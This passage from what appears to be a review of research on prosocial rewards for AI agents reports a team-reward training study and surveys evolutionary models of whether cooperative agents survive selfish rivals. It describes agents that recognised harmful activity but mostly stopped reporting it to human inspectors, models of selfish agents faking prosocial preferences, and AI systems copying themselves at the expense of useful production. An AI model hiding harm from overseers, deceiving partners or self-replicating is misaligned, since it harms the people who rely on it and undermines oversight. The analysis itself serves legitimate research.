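The seeds are also easy to exploit by design. The researchers kept only training examples in which the agent chose cooperation whatever the other team had done, and removed those that argued for retaliation. If a seed persuaded its team to cooperate in every round against a team that always defected, the team would lose 150 points, compared with 75 if it also defected in every round.

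### One reward for a whole team

In *Avalon-M1*, the company General Reasoning trained a model on a much wider range of tasks, including software development, financial trading and scientific research. A "CEO" agent can hire up to eight specialists for each task. The CEO and specialists are all copies of the same 120-billion-parameter model with different roles and memories, and they share files and a message board.

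General Reasoning added up a team's rewards on a task and gave every member the same credit. In most environments, it compared 16 attempts at each task. If a team beat the average of those attempts, training made everything its members had written more likely, including the work of a specialist that had contributed nothing. Within the team, this is full team reward (α = 1) and has the same credit-assignment problems. General Reasoning relied on large batches to average out the noise. It also set a time limit, so that teams benefited from dividing the work, and penalised teams that hired too few specialists.

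After 200 training steps, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks had risen from 46.3% to 51.8%. This average covers four team sizes, including a single agent, so it reflects individual skill as well as teamwork. At the end of training, teams with up to eight specialists scored 3.6 points higher on average than a lone agent. On the benchmarks where teams were ahead, a lone agent that had to write as much as the whole team recovered about four fifths of the gain. Teams had a clearer advantage in speed, reaching similar scores in about a third of the time.

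The agents also became more helpful to one another. The share of runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% towards 60%, and the share in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. A shared reward could produce both changes without any concern for others, because it makes a teammate's progress worth as much to an agent as its own.

### Cooperation outside the training tasks

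To see how the shared reward affected behaviour elsewhere, General Reasoning tested the model in several games at intervals from step 50 to step 200:

| Test | Step 50 | Between | Step 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods: share contributed | 49% | 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 | 51% |
| Public goods with punishment: share contributed | 94–97% | 94–97% | 94–97% |
| Stag Hunt: share choosing stag | 98% | steady decline after step 100 | 56% |
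| Shared fishery: catch requested, relative to the sustainable quota | 1.00–1.06 | 1.00–1.06 | 1.06 |
| Two rival teams: share of tokens spent against the other team | 56% | about 2% at steps 150–165 | 10–12% |

General Reasoning concludes that cooperation lasted when the rules enforced it or when it benefited the agents within the episode, and declined when it depended on trust. The contrast between the two public goods games supports the first part of that conclusion. The evidence for a decline is more mixed. Without punishment, contributions ended at about their step 50 level, so they fell only from their peak at step 100. The decline is much clearer in the Stag Hunt.

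In this Stag Hunt, eight agents played three rounds. A hunt succeeded if at least six chose stag, and an agent that chose hare always received 4 tokens. The average number of successful hunts fell from 2.97 to 1.47 out of three. In their written reasoning, at least 96% of agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff by step 150, up from 84% at step 50, but the share using explicitly self-interested language did not rise. One agent wrote that only four had hunted in the previous round, that it would need five others to join it, and that hare was the safe choice.

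This caution isn't concern for others, though. Suppose an agent expects each of the other seven to hunt independently with a probability of 56%. At least five of them will then hunt about a third of the time, so a selfish agent should join only if a successful hunt pays it about 12 tokens or more. A fully prosocial agent would also count the others' gains when exactly five of them hunt and its own choice decides whether they succeed. If joining doesn't shrink the others' shares, it should hunt for any payoff above about 2.7 tokens, which is less than the hare is worth. If training had taught the model to value others' payoffs as much as its own, it would have hunted despite these odds. Nobody else's payoff is weighed in either of the two excerpts of reasoning that General Reasoning published for this game.

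The caution may also have come from a different part of the training. In environments about building wealth, such as trading, General Reasoning used an objective designed to make agents avoid ruin. A model that learned to avoid risk there could have done the same in the Stag Hunt, but the company did not test this.

In the test with two rival teams, agents could spend tokens against the other team, keep them, give them to their own team or put them in a pool that benefited all eight agents. As training reduced hostility, agents kept more tokens and gave more to their own team, but the common pool never received more than 1%.

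Another test put eight agents in an imaginary crew that was running out of air, where two had to leave for the other six to survive. Enough agents left in every run up to step 190. At step 200, too few left in 2 of 30 runs. The crew held a lottery in those runs, but nothing forced the agents it picked to keep their word, and most of them refused to go. Nobody volunteered, and the air ran out.

### Reporting to people outside the team

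General Reasoning also tested three situations in which agents could take part in something harmful or report it to a human. The agents almost always refused to take part, at every stage of training. But reporting fell early and stayed low in two situations, and fell but later recovered in the third. In one of the two where it stayed low, every group raised a concern with a human inspector at step 50, but at most 7% did so from step 100 onwards. The agents' reasoning showed that most still recognised the problem when they did not report it.

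The company's explanation is that training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the team. This is plausible, since the shared reward counted only the team's results, like the rewards in the theorems about group loyalty. But the experiments do not isolate the cause, because General Reasoning did not train a single agent with the same amount of computing, or a team with individual rewards, for comparison. Training on individual rewards might have led to the same caution and silence. The tests also begin at step 50, so they don't show how the model behaved before this training.

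Even without a comparison, the results give little reason to expect a team reward to produce concern for others. They clearly show only that the agents learned to help teammates with work that earned a reward for the whole team. A designer who wants a model to consider people outside the team would have to include their welfare in the reward and test the model in situations where helping them earns the team nothing.

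## Evolutionary and market models: do prosocial agents survive selfish competitors?

Even if training gives an agent a lasting concern for others, its owner may replace it with a selfish rival that earns more. Economists have studied a similar problem in human populations since Güth and Yaari (1992) introduced the "indirect evolutionary approach", which works as follows:

- Each agent has a preference, such as a prosocial weight α, and acts on it.
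- When agents meet, they play an equilibrium of the game that their preferences create.
- Preferences whose holders receive higher material payoffs become more common, whatever those holders were trying to maximise.

A preference is evolutionarily stable if, once almost everyone has it, a few newcomers with any other preference earn less than the rest.

For AI agents, the preference is the reward the developer built in, and the material payoff is what the agent earns for its owner. Preferences spread when buyers copy the products that do best. An agent that earns less than its selfish partner, as prosocial agents often did in the simulations with strangers, can still spread as long as it earns more than selfish agents earn from one another.

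### When visible prosociality pays

Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, found that the answer depends on how one agent's action changes the other's incentives. In their game, two agents choose levels of effort, x and y, and the first receives

x(ky + m − x)

where m is a positive constant. The second agent receives y(kx + m − y). If k is positive, each agent's effort makes the other's effort more productive. The agents know each other's prosocial weights, and each maximises own + α × other's, so the first agent's best effort is

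x = [m + k(1 + α)y] / 2

With m = 6 and k = 0.5, two selfish agents choose an effort of 4 and receive 16 each. Two agents with α = 1 choose 6 and receive 18 each, the highest total possible. The table gives the material payoff of the agent in each row:

| | Selfish partner | Partner with α = 1/3 | Partner with α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish agent | 16.00 | 16.74 | 18.37 |
| Agent with α = 1/3 | 16.07 | 16.88 | 18.72 |
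| Agent with α = 1 | 15.43 | 16.20 | 18.00 |

An agent with a prosocial weight of 1/3 earns the most in every column. Against a selfish partner, this moderately prosocial agent raises its effort from 4 to 4.36. The partner then works harder too, because its own effort is now more productive, and the prosocial agent gains slightly more from this response than it loses through its own extra effort. The partner gains even more, but the prosocial weight still spreads because, in a large selfish population, a rare prosocial agent receives 16.07, while the selfish agents almost always meet one another and receive 16.

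Full team reward (α = 1) gives the best result if every agent has it, but it isn't stable. In a population where everyone has α = 1 and receives 18, a newcomer with α = 1/3 receives 18.72.

We can find the stable weight by asking how much extra effort pays off once the partner's response is included. If the agent raises x by one unit, a partner with weight α raises y by k(1 + α)/2. The agent's material payoff is therefore highest when

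ky + m − 2x + kx × k(1 + α)/2 = 0

A prosocial agent doesn't calculate this response. It chooses the effort at which

ky + m − 2x + αky = 0

When both agents choose the same effort, the two conditions agree if α = k(1 + α)/2, which gives

α = k/(2 − k)

The stable weight thus equals how much the partner raises its effort when the agent raises its own by one unit. It is 1/3 for k = 0.5 and approaches 1 as k approaches 1.

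DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, report the same formula and credit its general form to Possajennikov (2000), who, like Bolle (2000), extended the model to negative weights. At k = −0.5, each agent's effort makes the other's less productive, and the stable weight is a spiteful −0.2. A spiteful agent works harder than a selfish one would, so its partner works less, which benefits the spiteful agent. But selection on material payoffs can make a whole population worse off, since each agent receives 5.63 when everyone is spiteful, compared with 5.76 if everyone were selfish.

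### Partners that don't respond

Visible prosociality benefits an agent in this model only because partners respond to it, and DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that some rivals might not respond. Suppose some agents always choose an effort of 4, whoever their partner is. An agent with α = 1/3 paired with one of them would choose 4.33 and receive 15.89, less than the 16 that a fixed-effort agent receives when paired with another. Prosocial agents therefore cannot invade a population of fixed-effort agents.

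DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if agents are penalised more for reasoning about partners than for following a fixed rule, the fixed selfish action is the only stable strategy in a single game. But an agent that plays many games needs a separate rule for each. When the penalty for these rules was large enough, their simulated populations again settled on agents that maximise a prosocial or spiteful reward. On this account, a prosocial weight is more likely to survive in a general-purpose assistant than in a trading program built for one market.

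People don't always respond well to visibly cooperative machines. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly but not*, 1,152 people played social dilemmas with language-model agents that had selfish, cooperative or fair personas. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as human partners did, even though these agents sometimes broke their promises. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared about 600 participants in Japan with about 600 in the United States. American participants cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, while Japanese participants cooperated equally with both. Whether a prosocial product survives could therefore depend on the country where it is sold.

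### When partners cannot see the preference

Suppose everyone in the effort game has α = 1/3 and a selfish newcomer arrives. If the others can see that it is selfish, they reduce their effort from 4.5 to 4.36 when they meet it, and it receives 16.74, less than the 16.88 they receive when they meet each other. If they can't tell, they keep working at 4.5. The newcomer then chooses 4.13 and receives 17.02, so its selfishness spreads.

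A rare prosocial agent in a selfish population has the opposite problem. If its preference is hidden, its partners keep their effort at 4, and it receives 15.89 instead of 16 because it puts in extra effort without getting the response that would make up for it.

Evolution leads to selfish preferences when preferences are private and agents meet at random, as Alger and Weibull (2012) summarise in *Homo Moralis*. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) and Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) established this result for broad classes of games. Ok and Vega-Redondo cover finite populations and interactions among more than two agents, and Dekel et al. cover pairs in a very large population.

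Dekel and colleagues also found that only efficient outcomes can be stable when everyone can see each other's preferences. This goes further than the result of Bester and Güth, whose stable weight of 1/3 yields 16.88 when 18 is possible. The results differ because the models allow different newcomers. Dekel and colleagues include agents that behave like the majority when they meet it but cooperate fully with their own kind. In the effort game, such newcomers would receive 16.88 with the majority and 18 with one another, so they would spread. Economists call this a "secret handshake". DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the burden of such complicated behaviour may prevent it.

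Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, report that both results of Dekel and colleagues are robust to small changes in how often partners can see each other's preferences. Stability still requires efficiency if they nearly always can, and selfish behaviour if they almost never can.

### Faking a prosocial preference

If visibly prosocial agents are treated better, a selfish agent gains by appearing prosocial. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models the ability to deceive as evolving along with preferences. Each agent has a level of sophistication, and higher levels carry a larger fitness penalty. When two agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one sometimes deceives the other. It then sees the other's preferences and can make the other believe anything about what it will do. In all other meetings, the agents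 see each other's preferences.

Their test for whether cooperation survives compares the most an agent can gain by defecting from the efficient outcome with the "effective cost of deception". Each higher level has a cost, which is divided by the probability that an agent at that level deceives one at the lowest level. The effective cost is the smallest of these ratios. In games where agents can punish a partner they distrust, an efficient outcome is stable only if the gain is smaller than the effective cost.

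In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, defecting against a cooperator gains 1. Suppose the ability to deceive lowers an agent's payoff by 0.3 per game. If deception works half the time, the agent loses 0.6 per success, which is less than the gain of 1, so deceivers can invade a cooperative population. If it works only a quarter of the time, the loss per success is 1.2 and cooperation is stable. A buyer's tests of an agent's behaviour would help keep cooperation stable if they increased the loss from deception or made it less likely to succeed.

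Heller and Mohlin assume that equally sophisticated agents always see each other's preferences when they meet. This seemingly mild assumption is enough to make every stable outcome efficient, even when deceiving less sophisticated agents takes little effort. It may not hold for AI agents, since the owners of two copies of the same model could give them different hidden instructions.

### When like meets like

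Prosocial behaviour can survive without being visible if prosocial agents meet each other more often than chance would bring about. Alger and Weibull measure this with an index of assortativity:

σ = (chance that an agent of the common type meets its own type) − (chance that an agent of the rare type meets the common type)

They take the limit of this difference as the rare type's share of the population approaches zero. Agents meet at random when σ = 0 and meet only their own type when σ = 1.

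In the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma, a rare cooperator among defectors meets another cooperator with probability σ and receives 3, or else receives 0. Its average payoff is 3σ, while defectors receive about 1, so cooperation spreads if σ is above 1/3. This threshold equals the prosocial weight at which cooperation becomes worthwhile in that game, because σ takes the place of relatedness in Hamilton's rule.

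Alger and Weibull prove a more general result about the preference that Lu and colleagues trained into GPT-4o. An agent with this preference gives weight κ to the payoff it would receive if its partner acted the same way. Roughly, evolution favours κ = σ when preferences are hidden. Selfish agents survive if meetings are random (σ = 0), but in most games they lose out as soon as σ is positive. The exceptions include games where an agent's payoff doesn't depend on what its partner does.

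This preference can lead to the same behaviour as a prosocial reward term. In the effort game, agents with κ = 1/3 all choose an effort of 4.5, and so do agents with α = 1/3. If σ is also 1/3, an unrecognised selfish newcomer receives 16.74, less than the 16.88 the others receive. Meeting other selfish agents more often lowers its payoff as much as being recognised would.

Cooperative agents can have a large market share without any assortment. If 80% of agents are cooperative and meetings are random, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet a cooperator, so σ is 0. A platform on which one company's agents deal mainly with one another would have a higher σ, but that alone may not be enough to sustain cooperation among language models. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* tested giving agents fixed neighbours, which helps cooperation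 in evolutionary models, and found that it did not stabilize cooperation among the language models.

### When agents choose their partners

Wang and Wu let agents choose their partners and agree with them on how to play. Neither selfish agents nor agents given the full team reward are then certain to survive. Suppose a job needs a leader, who receives 5, and an assistant, who receives 1. If both agents try to lead, they receive 2 each, and if both try to assist, they receive nothing.

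A selfish agent always does better by leading, so two selfish agents both lead and receive 2 each. Two agents with α = 1 could take turns and average 3 each. But an agent with α = 1 does equally well by its own objective if it assists a selfish partner every time, because the total is still 6. It therefore has no reason to leave, even though it receives only 1 and its partner receives 5.

Wang and Wu report that every fixed combination of own payoff and total has this kind of weakness. For any α from 0 to 1, there is some game in which it puts its holders at a disadvantage. They identify two kinds of preference that do better:

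- A "morally constrained selfish" agent insists on the highest total first. Among the ways of achieving it, the agent prefers those that pay it more. In the example, it would leave a partner that always leads and take turns with another of its own kind.
- A "parochial efficient" agent values only partnerships with its own type, and within them it maximises the total.

The first kind can fail when preferences are hidden, because an agent that leaves a bad partner can't be sure the next one will keep to an agreement. The second kind still does at least as well as any competitor, because its members don't want to partner with other types and keep looking for one another.

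Parochialism helps an agent survive, but it can lower total welfare, as in the theorems of Han and colleagues. Wang and Wu's result avoids that problem because each pair's choices affect only the pair. A market would not have this protection if two cooperating agents could harm a third party, as the coding agents did in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment.

### An AI that cannot defect

In the models so far, the preferences that spread are the agents' own. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) instead studies the preferences of the people who use AI agents. Some users are selfish, and the others are conditional cooperators, who get an extra benefit when both sides cooperate. Nobody can see which type a user is.

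In Ao and Wu's model, each user chooses one of two agents to play a Prisoner's Dilemma on their behalf. A "moral AI" can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI can also defect. Both sides see which AI the other has chosen before they play. The illustrative payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for defecting against a cooperator, who gets 0. With these payoffs, an agent that weighted the other player's payoff at more than 2/3 of its own would also always cooperate, so the moral AI behaves like a strongly prosocial agent.

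Conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at 6 instead of 3. Without AI, they cooperate only if they expect at least half of their partners to do so. If fewer than half of users are conditional cooperators, everyone defects and receives 1. In this case, the cooperators' preferences don't affect their behaviour, so they don't reduce their payoffs.

The moral AI solves their problem, because a conditional cooperator who sees it knows that cooperating is safe. But a selfish user who sees it knows that defecting is safe. Ao and Wu's formulas give the following outcomes:

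| Conditional cooperators among users | All users with moral AI | Average payoff, conditional cooperators | Average payoff, selfish users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 28% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 16% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 4% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 30%, both groups average more than the 1 they would receive without the AI. But the selfish users gain more, so their preferences spread. As conditional cooperators become rarer, users with moral AI meet more defectors, and fewer users choose it. Once conditional cooperators fall to one sixth of the population, no one does. Everyone then defects again, and there are fewer conditional cooperators than before the AI arrived.

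At 30%, those who choose the moral AI receive an average material payoff of 0.9, less than they would get if everyone defected. They accept this because they value mutual cooperation for its own sake.

In the effort game, the best response to a visibly prosocial partner was to work harder, which helped that partner. Visibility has the opposite effect in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where a selfish player's best response to a partner who is certain to cooperate is to defect. Making a preference visible therefore protects it only if others' best responses benefit the agent that holds it.

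Ao and Wu change three of their assumptions:

- **Imperfect visibility.** If users see their partner's AI only 80% of the time, the moral AI is less useful, and demand for it ends earlier, when 20.8% of users are still conditional cooperators. Less visibility means less cooperation at first but also less erosion. The result requires visibility to stay above a minimum, which is one third with these payoffs.
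- **Occasional bypass.** If the constraint fails 10% of the time, the moral AI becomes slightly more attractive. Others still trust it enough to cooperate, and its user can sometimes avoid being exploited by defecting. Demand then lasts until conditional cooperators fall to 15.5%, so the erosion goes further.
- **A right to refuse.** If users can turn down a partner after seeing its AI, there is an equilibrium in which everyone chooses the moral AI and refuses anyone who doesn't. Even selfish users then need it to find partners. Everyone receives 3, and nothing selects against conditional cooperators.

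The right to refuse doesn't guarantee that good outcome, because equilibria that favour selfish users remain. For example, if a refused match gives a payoff of 0.5, such equilibria exist even when conditional cooperators make up only 8.3% of users, half the level at which erosion would otherwise stop. Users therefore face a coordination problem, and a platform could help by making refusal of unconstrained agents the default.

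An AI agent could also protect its user by cooperating only conditionally. Ao and Wu cite Tennenholtz (2004), who showed that programs able to read each other's code can sustain cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself receives 3 from each copy and 1 from each defector. Defectors receive 1 from everyone, so they gain no advantage over the program.

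Current disclosure standards provide much less information than that. Ao and Wu discuss the Agent2Agent protocol, under which an agent publishes an "Agent Card" with details such as its provider, version and capabilities, but the card does not certify how the agent will behave.

### AI agents as examples for people

Conditional cooperation is not always the best way to spread cooperation. In *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023) modelled a population in which humans and AI agents play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The journal version is *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro and colleagues, 2024). Humans copy the behaviour of others, with some preference for behaviour that earns more, while the AI agents never change theirs. A "Samaritan" AI cooperates with everyone. A "Discriminatory" AI recognises what its partner intends to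 do and cooperates only with partners who intend to cooperate.

Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. Discriminatory AI agents help only cooperators, so people earn more by cooperating once the AI share of the population times 2 exceeds 1, which means more than half the population must be AI agents. Samaritan agents also help defectors, so they never make cooperating more profitable than defecting. But they do set an example, and people who give little weight to earnings will often copy it.

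The preprint's equations for a very large population give the share of AI agents above which all humans end up cooperating:

| How strongly people favour high earners when copying (β) | Samaritan AI | Discriminatory AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 50% |

Samaritans do better when people give earnings little weight, and Discriminatory agents do better when people give earnings a lot of weight. Booker and colleagues found the same pattern in calculations for 100 humans. The published study adds that when people can tell humans from AI agents, cooperation is higher if they disregard how well the AI agents do.

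Neither kind of AI has to survive competition in this model. A Samaritan loses 1 each time it meets a defector, so in a population of defectors somebody would have to keep funding it. A government or charity might fund it to promote cooperation, but a company that deploys agents to make money would not.

### Who decides which agents spread

Unlike organisms in biological evolution, AI agents spread because people decide to build, allow and use them, and those people can consider more than what an agent earns.

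Developers already limit what users can select. Ao and Wu note that OpenAI and Anthropic impose some rules that users can't remove, and that Google lets developers adjust many of its filters but always blocks certain harms. A developer can therefore keep a constraint in place even when some users would earn more without it. But these rules mostly concern dangerous or offensive content, and nothing in Ao and Wu's description suggests that they stop an agent from bargaining aggressively.

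A regulator could require every user to use the moral AI. In Ao and Wu's example, both types of user would then receive 3, so selfish users would have no advantage. If the rule covered only some users, the others could still exploit them.

The size of the incentive needed to protect prosocial agents depends on the game. In the effort game with α = 1/3, a hidden selfish agent earns less than 1% more than its prosocial competitors. A small fine, or buyers with a slight preference for prosocial products, would cancel that advantage. In the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector among cooperators earns 4 instead of 3, so the fine or preference would have to be worth a third of a cooperator's earnings.

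The result also depends on whether buyers compare single agents or whole groups. A company that owns every robot in a warehouse has no reason to keep the robot that earns most at the others' expense. If it tries different rewards on whole fleets and keeps the fleet with the highest total earnings, it will choose α = 1 in the effort game, whereas competition among separately owned agents would lead to α = 1/3.

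Buyers may also judge too soon. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, compared selfish learners with learners that try to raise the pair's total payoff when the two payoffs are about equal and to close the gap when they are not. In a repeated game where cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2, two selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation in only about 6% of runs. When a selfish learner was paired with the other kind, most pairs ended up cooperating. The other kind loses a little at first by cooperating with a defector, then learns to cooperate conditionally, which gives its selfish partner a reason to cooperate too.

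McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules compete. Selfish learning won when rules changed about as quickly as the strategies they produced. When rules changed more slowly, the other rule routinely displaced it in many standard games. A buyer who replaces an agent after a few bad weeks may therefore discard one that would have earned more over a year.

These safeguards depend on people controlling which agents are copied. Ao and Wu describe a model by Ely and Szentes (2024) in which people lack that control and AI systems run machines that can build more machines containing the same AI. Systems that devote resources to copying themselves can spread at the expense of useful production, especially when outsiders can't fully see what they are doing.
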